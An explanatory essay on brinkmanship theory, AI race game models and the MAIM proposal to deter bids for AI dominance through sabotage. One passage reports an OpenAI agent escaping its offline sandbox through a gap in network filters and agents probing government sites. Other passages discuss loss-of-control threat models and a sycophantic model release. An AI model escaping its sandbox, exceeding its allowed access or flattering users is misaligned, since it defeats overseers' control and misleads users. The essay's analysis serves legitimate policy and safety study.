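# Brinkmanship in the Race to Advanced AI: Risk-Taking, Deterrence and the MAIM Proposal

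## How threatening a shared disaster can work

Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a risk of disaster that both sides of a dispute share, so that the other side gives way first. Strategists developed the theory during the Cold War for confrontations that risked nuclear war. Writers on artificial intelligence have since adopted it, because states and companies racing to build advanced AI may also expose one another to a shared danger, such as an AI system that escapes human direction or a war over who gets the technology first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of such a race in 2013. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. MAIM takes its name and much of its reasoning from nuclear deterrence.

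### The problem of a suicidal threat

To deter an opponent is to discourage it from acting. A state can deter by denial, making the action likely to fail, as a minefield does to an invasion. It can also deter by punishment, threatening harm beyond the action's failure, such as the bombing of the invader's cities. Either way, it usually draws a red line, an activity that it says or implies will trigger its response.

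During the Cold War the two superpowers reached mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a nuclear first strike brings a devastating reply. MAD makes nuclear threats hard to believe, because carrying one out would be suicidal. If a leader promises to launch unless the rival withdraws, the rival can reasonably expect the leader not to do it. The rival can also advance in steps too small to be worth a war, which *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, San Diego, calls "salami tactics". Yet nuclear powers have pressed demands on one another and sometimes got their way. In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba under American pressure, though neither government wanted a war.

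In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) offered a solution to this puzzle. Schelling ordinarily advises a threatener to say "I will" and never "I may", since "I may" admits that the choice is still open, and the opponent can guess how a sane person would choose. The exception is a threat in which the final decision is "not altogether under the threatener's control". Schelling calls this the threat that leaves something to chance, because the threatener threatens to create a risk of disaster rather than to choose disaster itself. Suppose that Soviet pressure on Berlin puts both sides' forces on alert, which makes false alarms, panic and misread signals more likely. The pressure then raises the risk of war even if nobody in Washington would choose it. Moscow doesn't have to believe that the American president is suicidal, only that both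 governments could lose control of the crisis.

Schelling gives the everyday example of two people quarrelling in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. Starting to rock the boat is more persuasive, but only if the boat might really tip over.

Schelling therefore describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper on the way down, rather than a cliff edge where one can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. Neither the climber nor the onlookers can tell exactly how likely a slip is. A climber roped to a rival cannot credibly threaten to jump, but can take another step down and raise the risk that both will fall. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling developed this into an account of crises as competitions in risk-taking, in which the side that first finds the risk too great loses.

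Strategists also speak of an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe actions that gives the other side chances to back down. Schelling argued that each rung, such as a limited war, both inflicts losses and raises the odds of a general war. He concluded that threatening a limited war can deter an opponent even when the side making the threat expects to lose that limited war.

### How much risk a side will bear

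A little algebra shows who should win such a contest. Let W be the value that a party puts on prevailing, Y the value of yielding and D the value of disaster, with W the highest and D the lowest. If the party stands firm and the risk of disaster is p, it expects (1 − p)W + pD, on the assumption that it prevails whenever disaster does not strike. If it yields, it gets Y for certain. Standing firm is better as long as

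p < (W − Y)/(W − D).

The right-hand side is the party's tolerable risk, the highest probability of disaster at which it still prefers standing firm to giving way. The numerator is what it would lose by yielding, and the denominator is the difference in value between the best outcome and the worst.

If a party values winning at W = 1, yielding at Y = 0.4 and disaster at D = 0, the highest risk of disaster it will tolerate is 0.6. A rival with the same W and D but with Y = 0.8 will tolerate a risk of only 0.2, because it loses little by yielding. If the risk climbs slowly from zero, the rival drops out at 0.2, and the first party wins without coming near its own limit. If the disaster is worse, with D = −1 for both, the limits fall to 0.3 and 0.1, and the same side still wins, at a lower level of risk.

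The order can change if the disaster is worse for one side than for the other. Matthew Kroenig has argued that states with superior nuclear arsenals, which can limit the damage to themselves, will risk more at the brink. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott compare this to one of the roped climbers cutting the rope before pushing the other off. They add that the knife may be blunt, or the other climber may see it and act first.

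A party that threatens a shared disaster must accept some risk to itself, even if the other side complies. Schelling imagined a driver, held up by an armed hitchhiker, who floors the accelerator until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The car may crash before the hitchhiker has had time to obey. Let p be the chance of a crash if the hitchhiker refuses, and ap the smaller chance if he complies. Schelling's conditions in effect require p to exceed the risk the hitchhiker will tolerate and ap to stay below the risk the driver will tolerate. Suppose the hitchhiker's limit is 0.6 and the driver's is 0.2. If a is one half, no speed works, because any p above 0.6 exposes the driver to a risk of more than 0.3. If a is one quarter, a p just above 0.6 exposes the driver to a risk of about 0.15, and the threat works. A less resolute party can therefore still coerce a more resolute one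 if the other side can comply quickly.

This matters most for what Schelling called compellent threats, which aim to make an opponent do something or stop doing it. A deterrent threat requires no action until the opponent crosses a line, but whoever makes a compellent threat often has to start causing harm or danger and continue until the opponent gives in. Schelling considered a 1 per cent risk of enormous disaster for each week of defiance. Over 23 weeks that compounds to slightly more than 20 per cent, so if the rival in the example above, with its limit of 0.2, expected the contest to last that long, it would do better to yield at once. Surviving the first few weeks would be little evidence that the risk was low.

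So far each side has known what it faces. Robert Powell, a political scientist at Berkeley, dropped that assumption in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), which treats a crisis as a sequence of bargaining moves between states that are each unsure of the other's resolve. A small extension of the formula (much simpler than Powell's game) gives the flavour. Let q be the probability, in one party's eyes, that the rival will yield after one more risky step, and suppose that the party itself will yield if the rival does not. The step is then worth taking only while its risk stays below

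q(W − Y)/[q(W − Y) + (Y − D)].

The party with Y = 0.4 will accept a risk of only 0.13 if it thinks its rival is very unlikely to back down (q = 0.1). The softer rival, with Y = 0.8, will accept 0.18 if it is confident that the other side is about to back down (q = 0.9). The side with less at stake may therefore win on reputation alone, which gives every state a reason to look more resolute than it is.

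None of these expressions includes military strength. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, observed that standard accounts of brinkmanship leave it out largely by assumption, although decision makers in some real crises seem to have faced a trade-off between power and risk. More force improves a state's chances in a limited fight but also makes the fight more likely to get out of hand. The main result of Powell's modified model is that the challenger brings less military power to bear when resolve is more likely to favour the defender. Presumably this is because a resolute defender will not back down quickly, which leaves the challenger exposed to the danger it has created.

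Some coercion may require very little risk-taking. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on conventional threats in nuclear crises, argues that a challenger needs a limited option that can succeed militarily while staying within the escalation thresholds it has set for itself. On this view, a skilled challenger keeps the risk down while applying pressure, whereas Schelling's threatener lets the risk rise.

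### Where the chance comes from

The Cuban missile crisis shows how accidents, subordinates and misreadings can weaken leaders' control. President Kennedy's naval quarantine of the island put pressure on the Soviet government partly by making it possible that somebody would fire. Within days, several things happened that neither leader had ordered. As Pauly and McDermott recount, a confused American U-2 spy-plane pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that scrambled to intercept the plane carried nuclear-tipped missiles under standard alert procedures. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. American early-warning radars, which crews had hastily turned to face south, were prone to reporting missiles that did not exist.

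Nikita Khrushchev gave way, which fits the theory if he was willing to tolerate less risk than Kennedy. This support for the theory is weaker than it seems, because the main evidence of how much risk each man would tolerate is the outcome itself. Kennedy had also privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, so the crisis ended partly through a bargain.

Pauly and McDermott use the same events against Schelling. They argue that someone has to decide how to respond to a stray aircraft before it can start a nuclear war, and that decision-makers on both sides still had a choice. They replace the smooth slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down, perhaps injured, and can still decide whether to climb back. If leaders are rational and keep that choice, nobody ever takes the last step, and it is unclear why anyone should be afraid. Powell made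 this point in 1985, writing that the implausibility of the final irrational act "implies that there is nothing to be left to chance".

Their own answer is that the danger comes largely from the decision makers' psychology. Anger makes people seek risk and overrate their chances of winning, while fear makes them cautious. Leaders overestimate their control over events and see more unity and planning in an adversary than there is. A desire for revenge can make retaliation attractive even when it is no longer useful. If this is right, the quantities in the tolerable-risk formula are unstable. Pressure that humiliates a rival may make it less willing to yield. If the value it puts on yielding falls from 0.8 to 0.4, its tolerable risk triples from 0.2 to 0.6.

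Much of this is compatible with Schelling, who listed panic, madness, faulty information and misuse of authority among the sources of chance and discussed the "imperfect process of decision" inside governments at length. Pauly and McDermott in effect explain why a threat that leaves something to chance can frighten people even when no machine has taken over the decision. The formula can still describe incentives even if no leader computes it. But their account is incompatible with the idea that a government can choose a 5 per cent risk and get 5 per cent. Nor can a government easily fake the risk. In 1969 President Nixon tried to persuade North Vietnam that he was too angry to restrain, partly by sending nuclear-armed bombers towards Soviet airspace. The North Vietnamese concluded that he was calculating. Had they thought him truly mad, they would have had little reason to concede, since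 a madman might not stop when they complied.

It is much less certain that such threats have often worked than that they could. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, that nuclear weapons fall short as instruments of coercion, and elsewhere they write of a "brinkmanship myth". *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable on the Pauly and McDermott article, raised similar doubts. Joshua Rovner suggested that threats of this kind may produce neither leverage nor escalation. Jacques Hymans recalled the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that statesmen in July 1914 gave up control of events rather than losing it. Pauly and McDermott replied to Rovner that the net effect "is as yet unclear", which seems fair. They also suggested that Vladimir Putin may not know in advance where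 his own red lines are. If so, a rival cannot be sure of staying just short of them.

### Threat, price and attack

A race to build advanced AI can create danger in ways that look alike from outside but work differently. In brinkmanship proper, one party raises the risk to threaten its rival. That party wants the rival to notice, and the danger should subside once the rival yields.

A developer may also take risks to move faster. One that skips safety tests to finish first accepts some chance of disaster, but it gains nothing from alarming its competitors and may prefer to hide what it skipped. Developers in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman take this kind of risk, and they do not use it to frighten each other.

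A deliberate attack creates risk in another way. A state that disables a rival's AI project, as MAIM envisages, chooses to attack, and chance then affects the damage and the rival's response. To deter its rival by threatening such an attack, the state has to convince the rival that it would choose to carry it out, a difficulty that Schelling's rocking boat was meant to avoid.

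## How racing leads AI developers to accept more risk

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated how much safety AI developers would give up to finish first if each acted in its own interest. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the report, and a journal version followed in 2016. The three were surprised to find that developers may take more risk when they know more about one another.

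### The model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never turn theirs on, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

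A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with recklessness. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that extra point will seldom change who wins. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up half of its precautions, provided the strongest team does not respond.

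Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others. How far they cut them depends on what the teams know.

### What the teams know

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. (This is less odd than it sounds, since a developer may know its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is.) Every team then chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of watching an equally careful rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e) = se. The cut therefore gains the team seε/μ. It also costs ε/n, because the team might have won anyway and now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster when it does. In equilibrium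 the gain and the cost are equal, so

s = μ/(en),

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 1 take half of the possible precautions, and the probability of disaster is 0.5.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', its safety will depend on x. The most capable team wins in equilibrium, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)^(n − 1). Cutting safety now lets it overtake rivals slightly more capable than itself. How many it overtakes depends on how quickly scores rise with capability, which is 1 − s′(x), where s′ is the slope of s. Balancing gain against cost gives

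e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

The solution is a straight line, s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so less capable teams take fewer precautions. Averaging 1 − s(x) over the winner's likely capability gives a disaster probability of 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], as long as μ is no greater than en − e + 1. For the two enemies, the probability is 0.67.

When everybody knows everybody's capability, what matters is the lead Δ that the best team has over the runner-up. Say that the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. These are equal when

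s = Δ/e,

so this is the leader's choice, up to a maximum of 1. With any more safety, the leader would tempt the runner-up to overtake. With any less, it would be running a risk for nothing. For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead, with e = 0.5, chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is worth 0.3 to it, but it also gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting the leader win.

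The average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). The disaster probability is therefore 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ is at most e. For larger μ, some leaders have a bigger lead than complete safety requires, which adds (μ − e)^(n + 1)/[e(n + 1)μ^n] to that formula.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
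| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

*Probability of disaster in equilibrium, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

### What raises the risk

The formula for tolerable risk in the account of brinkmanship above helps to explain why enmity matters. If a team values winning at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e and disaster at 0, it would accept a disaster risk of up to e to beat a rival that is sure to succeed safely. If the rival has only a probability s of avoiding disaster, letting it win is worth (1 − e)s, and the tolerable risk rises to 1 − (1 − e)s. One team's recklessness therefore makes it more reasonable for another to take risks. In the example, the runner-up's tolerable risk would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, exactly the risk it would have to run to overtake.

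Reducing enmity lowers the risk whatever the teams know, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Secrecy limits this benefit. For two teams with μ = 1, as enmity (e) approaches zero, the risk falls to zero with public information but only to a third with private information. Teams with so little enmity end up with almost the same score, so a team can overtake many possible rivals with a very small cut in safety.

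Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when teams know no one's capability, including their own, and when they know everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams increases the danger only if capability matters little relative to risk-taking. With enmity between teams at e = 0.5 and the relative importance of capability at μ = 4, five teams are slightly safer than two (a disaster probability of 0.040 against 0.047), because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win among five. A higher μ always reduces the danger. Technology largely determines μ, but Armstrong and colleagues propose steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

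Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public information. Which of those two is safer depends on how much capability matters. If μ is below e, algebra shows that public information is safer whenever enmity is less than total. As μ grows, private information becomes safer, and for two teams with e = 0.5 the switch happens at μ = 5/3. This is because a reckless team with private information must be weak and can win only if all its rivals are weak too, which quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows, whereas with public information the winner can be reckless whenever the top two teams are close in capability.

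### Whether openness helps

This result depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a higher score only improves a state's odds. Decisiveness is the paper's term for how strongly the score affects those odds. In one example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above 6, and less dangerous when it is below 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 per cent of the time. If luck matters more than this, closely matched rivals gain little by cutting corners, and knowing that they are close does less harm.

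Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides still published important results. Once it became clearer how to build a bomb, the Americans expanded their project quickly and went ahead with the first test despite a worry that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Some of the paper's other cases fit its model less well. The American missile build-up after 1957, which it cites as a risky response to an overestimated rival, was mainly a decision to build more missiles, while the model is about skipping precautions.

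Teams in the 2013 model also choose only once, so they cannot respond to what a rival does. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2021) model a race that unfolds over time. They found that a wider gap between leader and laggard can raise the risk among bitter rivals, whereas in the 2013 model a longer lead always makes the leader safer.

Watching a rival may also make it possible to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If detection is slow enough, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain. But when the firms don't fully trust each other to be rational, faster detection can backfire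 by tempting each to wait for the other to stop first.

In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger of getting ahead of that research is low, firms race. When it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Holding back is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models until release, since a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds. Being able to check a rival's conduct can therefore support restraint, even though knowing its capability may tempt a firm to cut corners. In practice, the same disclosure often reveals both conduct and capability.

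The political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further in supporting openness, in her essay for the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell their rivals' progress or intentions. A faster race might therefore be more stable if governments could follow it through published test results and signs of how much computing power each project uses. She cites the early Cold War, with its crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, as an example of the danger of uncertainty.

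Kreps mostly worries about a war that begins in a misjudgement, while Armstrong and colleagues mostly worry about an accident with a badly tested system. Both could be right about openness, in which case it would make such a war less likely but an accident more likely. Speed is harder to defend than openness, because in the race model a team goes faster only by giving up safety, and Kreps assumes the transparency that is supposed to make speed tolerable. She also concedes that a state that opens up while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage.

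### Reasons not to race

The 2013 model leaves out most of the ways states deal with one another, including threats, sabotage and agreements. Armstrong and colleagues also set aside enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success and would accept any level of risk.

The lack of agreements matters because the teams would benefit from one. If the two enemies who know nothing about their capabilities both promised to take every precaution, each could expect a payoff of 0.5, twice what it gets in equilibrium. But a team that trusted its rival to keep the promise could raise its own payoff to 0.54 by cutting its safety to 0.82. That gain is small, but without enforcement it is enough to break the agreement. If enmity is only 0.5, the teams choose complete safety in equilibrium even without an agreement.

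Game theorists call the first situation a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the case for racing in these terms before disputing it. They assign each side a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one state races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

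Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that these payoffs are wrong for a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual reason to race is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to nullify its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman accept this premise but argue that it implies three dangers, all of which a state would have to avoid to gain anything from racing. Rivals who believed the premise would have reason to attack the leading project before it finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped human control. And if the builders did keep control, they could dominate their own country as easily as foreign ones, undermining the democracy they meant to defend.

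Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, which uses illustrative payoffs, both sides get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so verification could be useful even if it were far from perfect. But the conclusion depends on preferring joint restraint to winning alone, and a government that is confident of controlling its system may not. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state would rationally go ahead. It sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that holding back would let its rival build one, and it considers these outcomes equally bad. Their argument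 is strongest against people who think superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful but see little danger in building it quickly.

### Corner-cutting and calls to slow down

Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same collection as Kreps that competition is already making companies careless. By 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of the change, but he argues that they don't explain releases such as a version of GPT-4o so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it. He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. This evidence doesn't show how much risk competition has added, but a written policy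 that allows a company to match a rival's lower standards is close to the downward ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues described.

In 2026 the same companies began to talk about slowing down, and sometimes did. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was meant to train offline found a gap in the company's network filters and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models because its safety case had assumed this could not happen, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). The pause ended on 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it was the company's second in three months and that OpenAI expected to need more pauses.

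OpenAI's pause is consistent with the equilibrium in the 2013 model, where developers take some precautions, but fewer than they would if they coordinated. OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause, since its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites and any further incident would have hurt it more than its competitors. The only disaster in the model harms everyone equally, so the model may understate how careful a company will be about smaller accidents that mainly hurt itself.

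In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report that it had more than 1,300 signatures by September. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown that month and followed it in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In it, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on what developers do. The race model also assumes that developers affect the odds, but it has competition determine which odds they choose. Amodei had said in January that he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

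Anthropic has also acted alone. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are a real sacrifice, but a leader can slow down somewhat without losing its place, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already observed that Anthropic was winning. In the public-information case, a self-interested leader gives up some of its lead for safety. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. The difference between that and 14 days roughly indicates how much more caution Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too.

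So far there is more evidence that developers want to leave the equilibrium than that they are leaving it. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. President Trump had said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Better evidence that developers are leaving the equilibrium would be a close competitor matching Anthropic's delay because it could see that Anthropic was sticking to that delay.

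## How MAIM would deter a bid for AI dominance

MAIM relies on sabotage, which the 2013 model leaves out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI.

### From threat to restraint

According to the MAIM argument, states have reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project without first working out whether the rival would keep control of the AI. If the rival keeps control, it may gain a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over other states, including the ability to nullify their nuclear deterrents. If it loses control, the AI itself endangers every state.

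According to the paper, the most likely route to either outcome is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development in which many AIs design the next generation. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that states in a race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. For the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of about three in a million on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times as high, but it could still look reasonable to the state taking it. A state that values monopoly at 1, disaster at 0 and domination by its rival at 0.2 would tolerate a risk of up to 80 per cent to avoid domination. Other countries might step in because they would suffer the disaster but not share the benefits of the monopoly.

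Rivals could probably disable a threatening AI project, because large projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point to hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in datacenters too big and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Rivals also have a strong motive to disable such a project.

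In the last step, states foresee all this and hold back. Whether a state does so depends on how likely it thinks sabotage is. Suppose that a state values a superintelligence under its own control at 1, disaster at 0 and today's balance of power at 0.6, and that its own project carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster. Finishing the project is then worth 0.8, a gain of 0.2. If a failed attempt leaves the state 0.05 worse off than holding back, through wasted money and new hostility, it should go ahead unless it puts the chance of sabotage above 80 per cent. If it also believes that its rival will win if it holds back, so that holding back is worth only 0.2, that threshold rises to 92 per cent. Mutual vulnerability therefore matters, because a state is easier to deter if it trusts that the same threat will stop its rival.

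Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this standoff already exists, because the great powers can sabotage each other's AI projects and have reason to, whether or not they have signed an agreement. They also claim that states should preserve it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the policy analysts Wildeford and Delaney criticize the paper for blurring the two claims. A reader who defended MAIM in a comment on their article conceded that the paper could have been clearer, and drew roughly the distinction made here. The first claim depends on facts that may change, such as the need to concentrate huge numbers of chips in a few places. The second implies that states should keep their projects vulnerable even if those facts do change.

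There is little public evidence for the first claim. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks why nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. Perhaps no project has come close enough to provoke them, and outsiders might never hear of successful covert sabotage. But deterrence requires developers to expect an attack, and sabotage that nobody has threatened or noticed gives them little reason to expect one.

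### The ladder and the measures meant to steady it

The paper sets out an escalation ladder that begins with espionage against a rival, then moves up through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on datacenters. The top rung is wider hostilities, which threaten things unrelated to AI. Such a ladder gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough before trying harsher ones, as Abecassis notes.

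Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff would arise by default but that states would need to maintain it. They want states to declare their escalation ladders in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack on an AI project for the start of a war. They also want large datacenters built far from cities, as missile silos usually were, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state trying to deter such a strike might instead place its datacenters near civilians, which would make escalation look more likely.

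The paper also advises states against fortifying their AI projects against attack. Its model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A good enough defence would have let one side strike first without fearing retaliation, so each side accepted that it would stay vulnerable. A fortified datacenter would similarly suggest that its owner meant to finish a dangerous project whatever anyone else did. But the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, observes in the same collection that this seems to have contributed to Russia's work on weapons that can evade missile defences, such as a nuclear-powered torpedo.

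Other proposals would let states check or stop a project without attacking it. Inspections could distinguish destabilising research from ordinary commercial services. AI systems might carry out these inspections and, to protect the site's secrets, report only whether it was complying. Joint off-switches would let several states halt a project that alarmed them.

Some RAND strategists would stabilize the race in nearly the opposite way. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience makes an attack less tempting, but it also weakens the threat on which MAIM depends. The vulnerability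 that MAIM requires may also be hard to arrange. Mueller points out that the American industry is large and highly redundant, and that the government would have to persuade the private firms that own most of it to stay exposed.

Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to be temporary. In their conclusion, states grow richer from less dangerous uses of AI, and relations between them improve. The states then carry out a recursion together, slowly, under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. MAIM would delay superintelligence until states could build it jointly. But supervising a recursion would require at least as much access to one another's research as policing a ban on recursion, so states would have to build trust and establish inspections during the standoff.

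### Prevention instead of retaliation

Although MAIM takes its name from MAD, the two work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to bring dominance or loss of control |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project is complete |
| What it hits first | The attacker's country | The AI project |
| What the responder has to detect | Missiles in flight | Progress in research |
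| How it deters | By punishment | Mainly by denial |

*How the two forms of deterrence differ.*

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work, including an unmistakable red line, clear attribution and weapons sure to survive a first strike. They find most of these conditions missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of the conditions are the wrong tests for MAIM, because it does not depend on retaliation. A state disrupts a rival's project to stop it, so the state does not need to survive an attack first. It also does not have to claim responsibility, since a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

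This reply deals with attribution and second strikes, but it doesn't solve the problem of the red line. It makes that problem harder in one respect, because a state practising MAIM has to act on a forecast, whereas a state under nuclear attack knows that the attack has happened. The paper is not quite consistent here, since its abstract refers to "preventive sabotage" and its conclusion to a "retaliatory response". Mueller distinguishes pre-emption, which forestalls an attack that the other side is about to make and may be legal, from prevention, which weakens a rival who may become dangerous later and is usually illegal. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM pre-emption, but a project to build superintelligence is not yet an attack.

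### Whether the first superintelligence would be decisive

Fearon disputes the premise that the winner of the race could dominate a nuclear-armed rival. The winner would need either to destroy the rival's nuclear forces in one strike or to build a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligent planner could not be confident of success. A threatened state could get around defences by using decoys, or by smuggling bombs into the winner's country instead of firing missiles. North Korea's economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and Fearon expects nuclear weapons to protect states that lose the AI race in the same way.

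He concedes that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders would defeat these precautions, though he thinks this fanciful. He also allows that less dramatic advances might weaken existing nuclear forces and set off an expensive arms race to restore them. He has no considered view on the danger from AI systems acting on their own, so his argument undercuts only half of MAIM's opening premise. If he is right, most of the motive for sabotage has to come from fear of losing control of AI. But a government worried enough about that to attack a rival's project would have equally good reason to stop its own.

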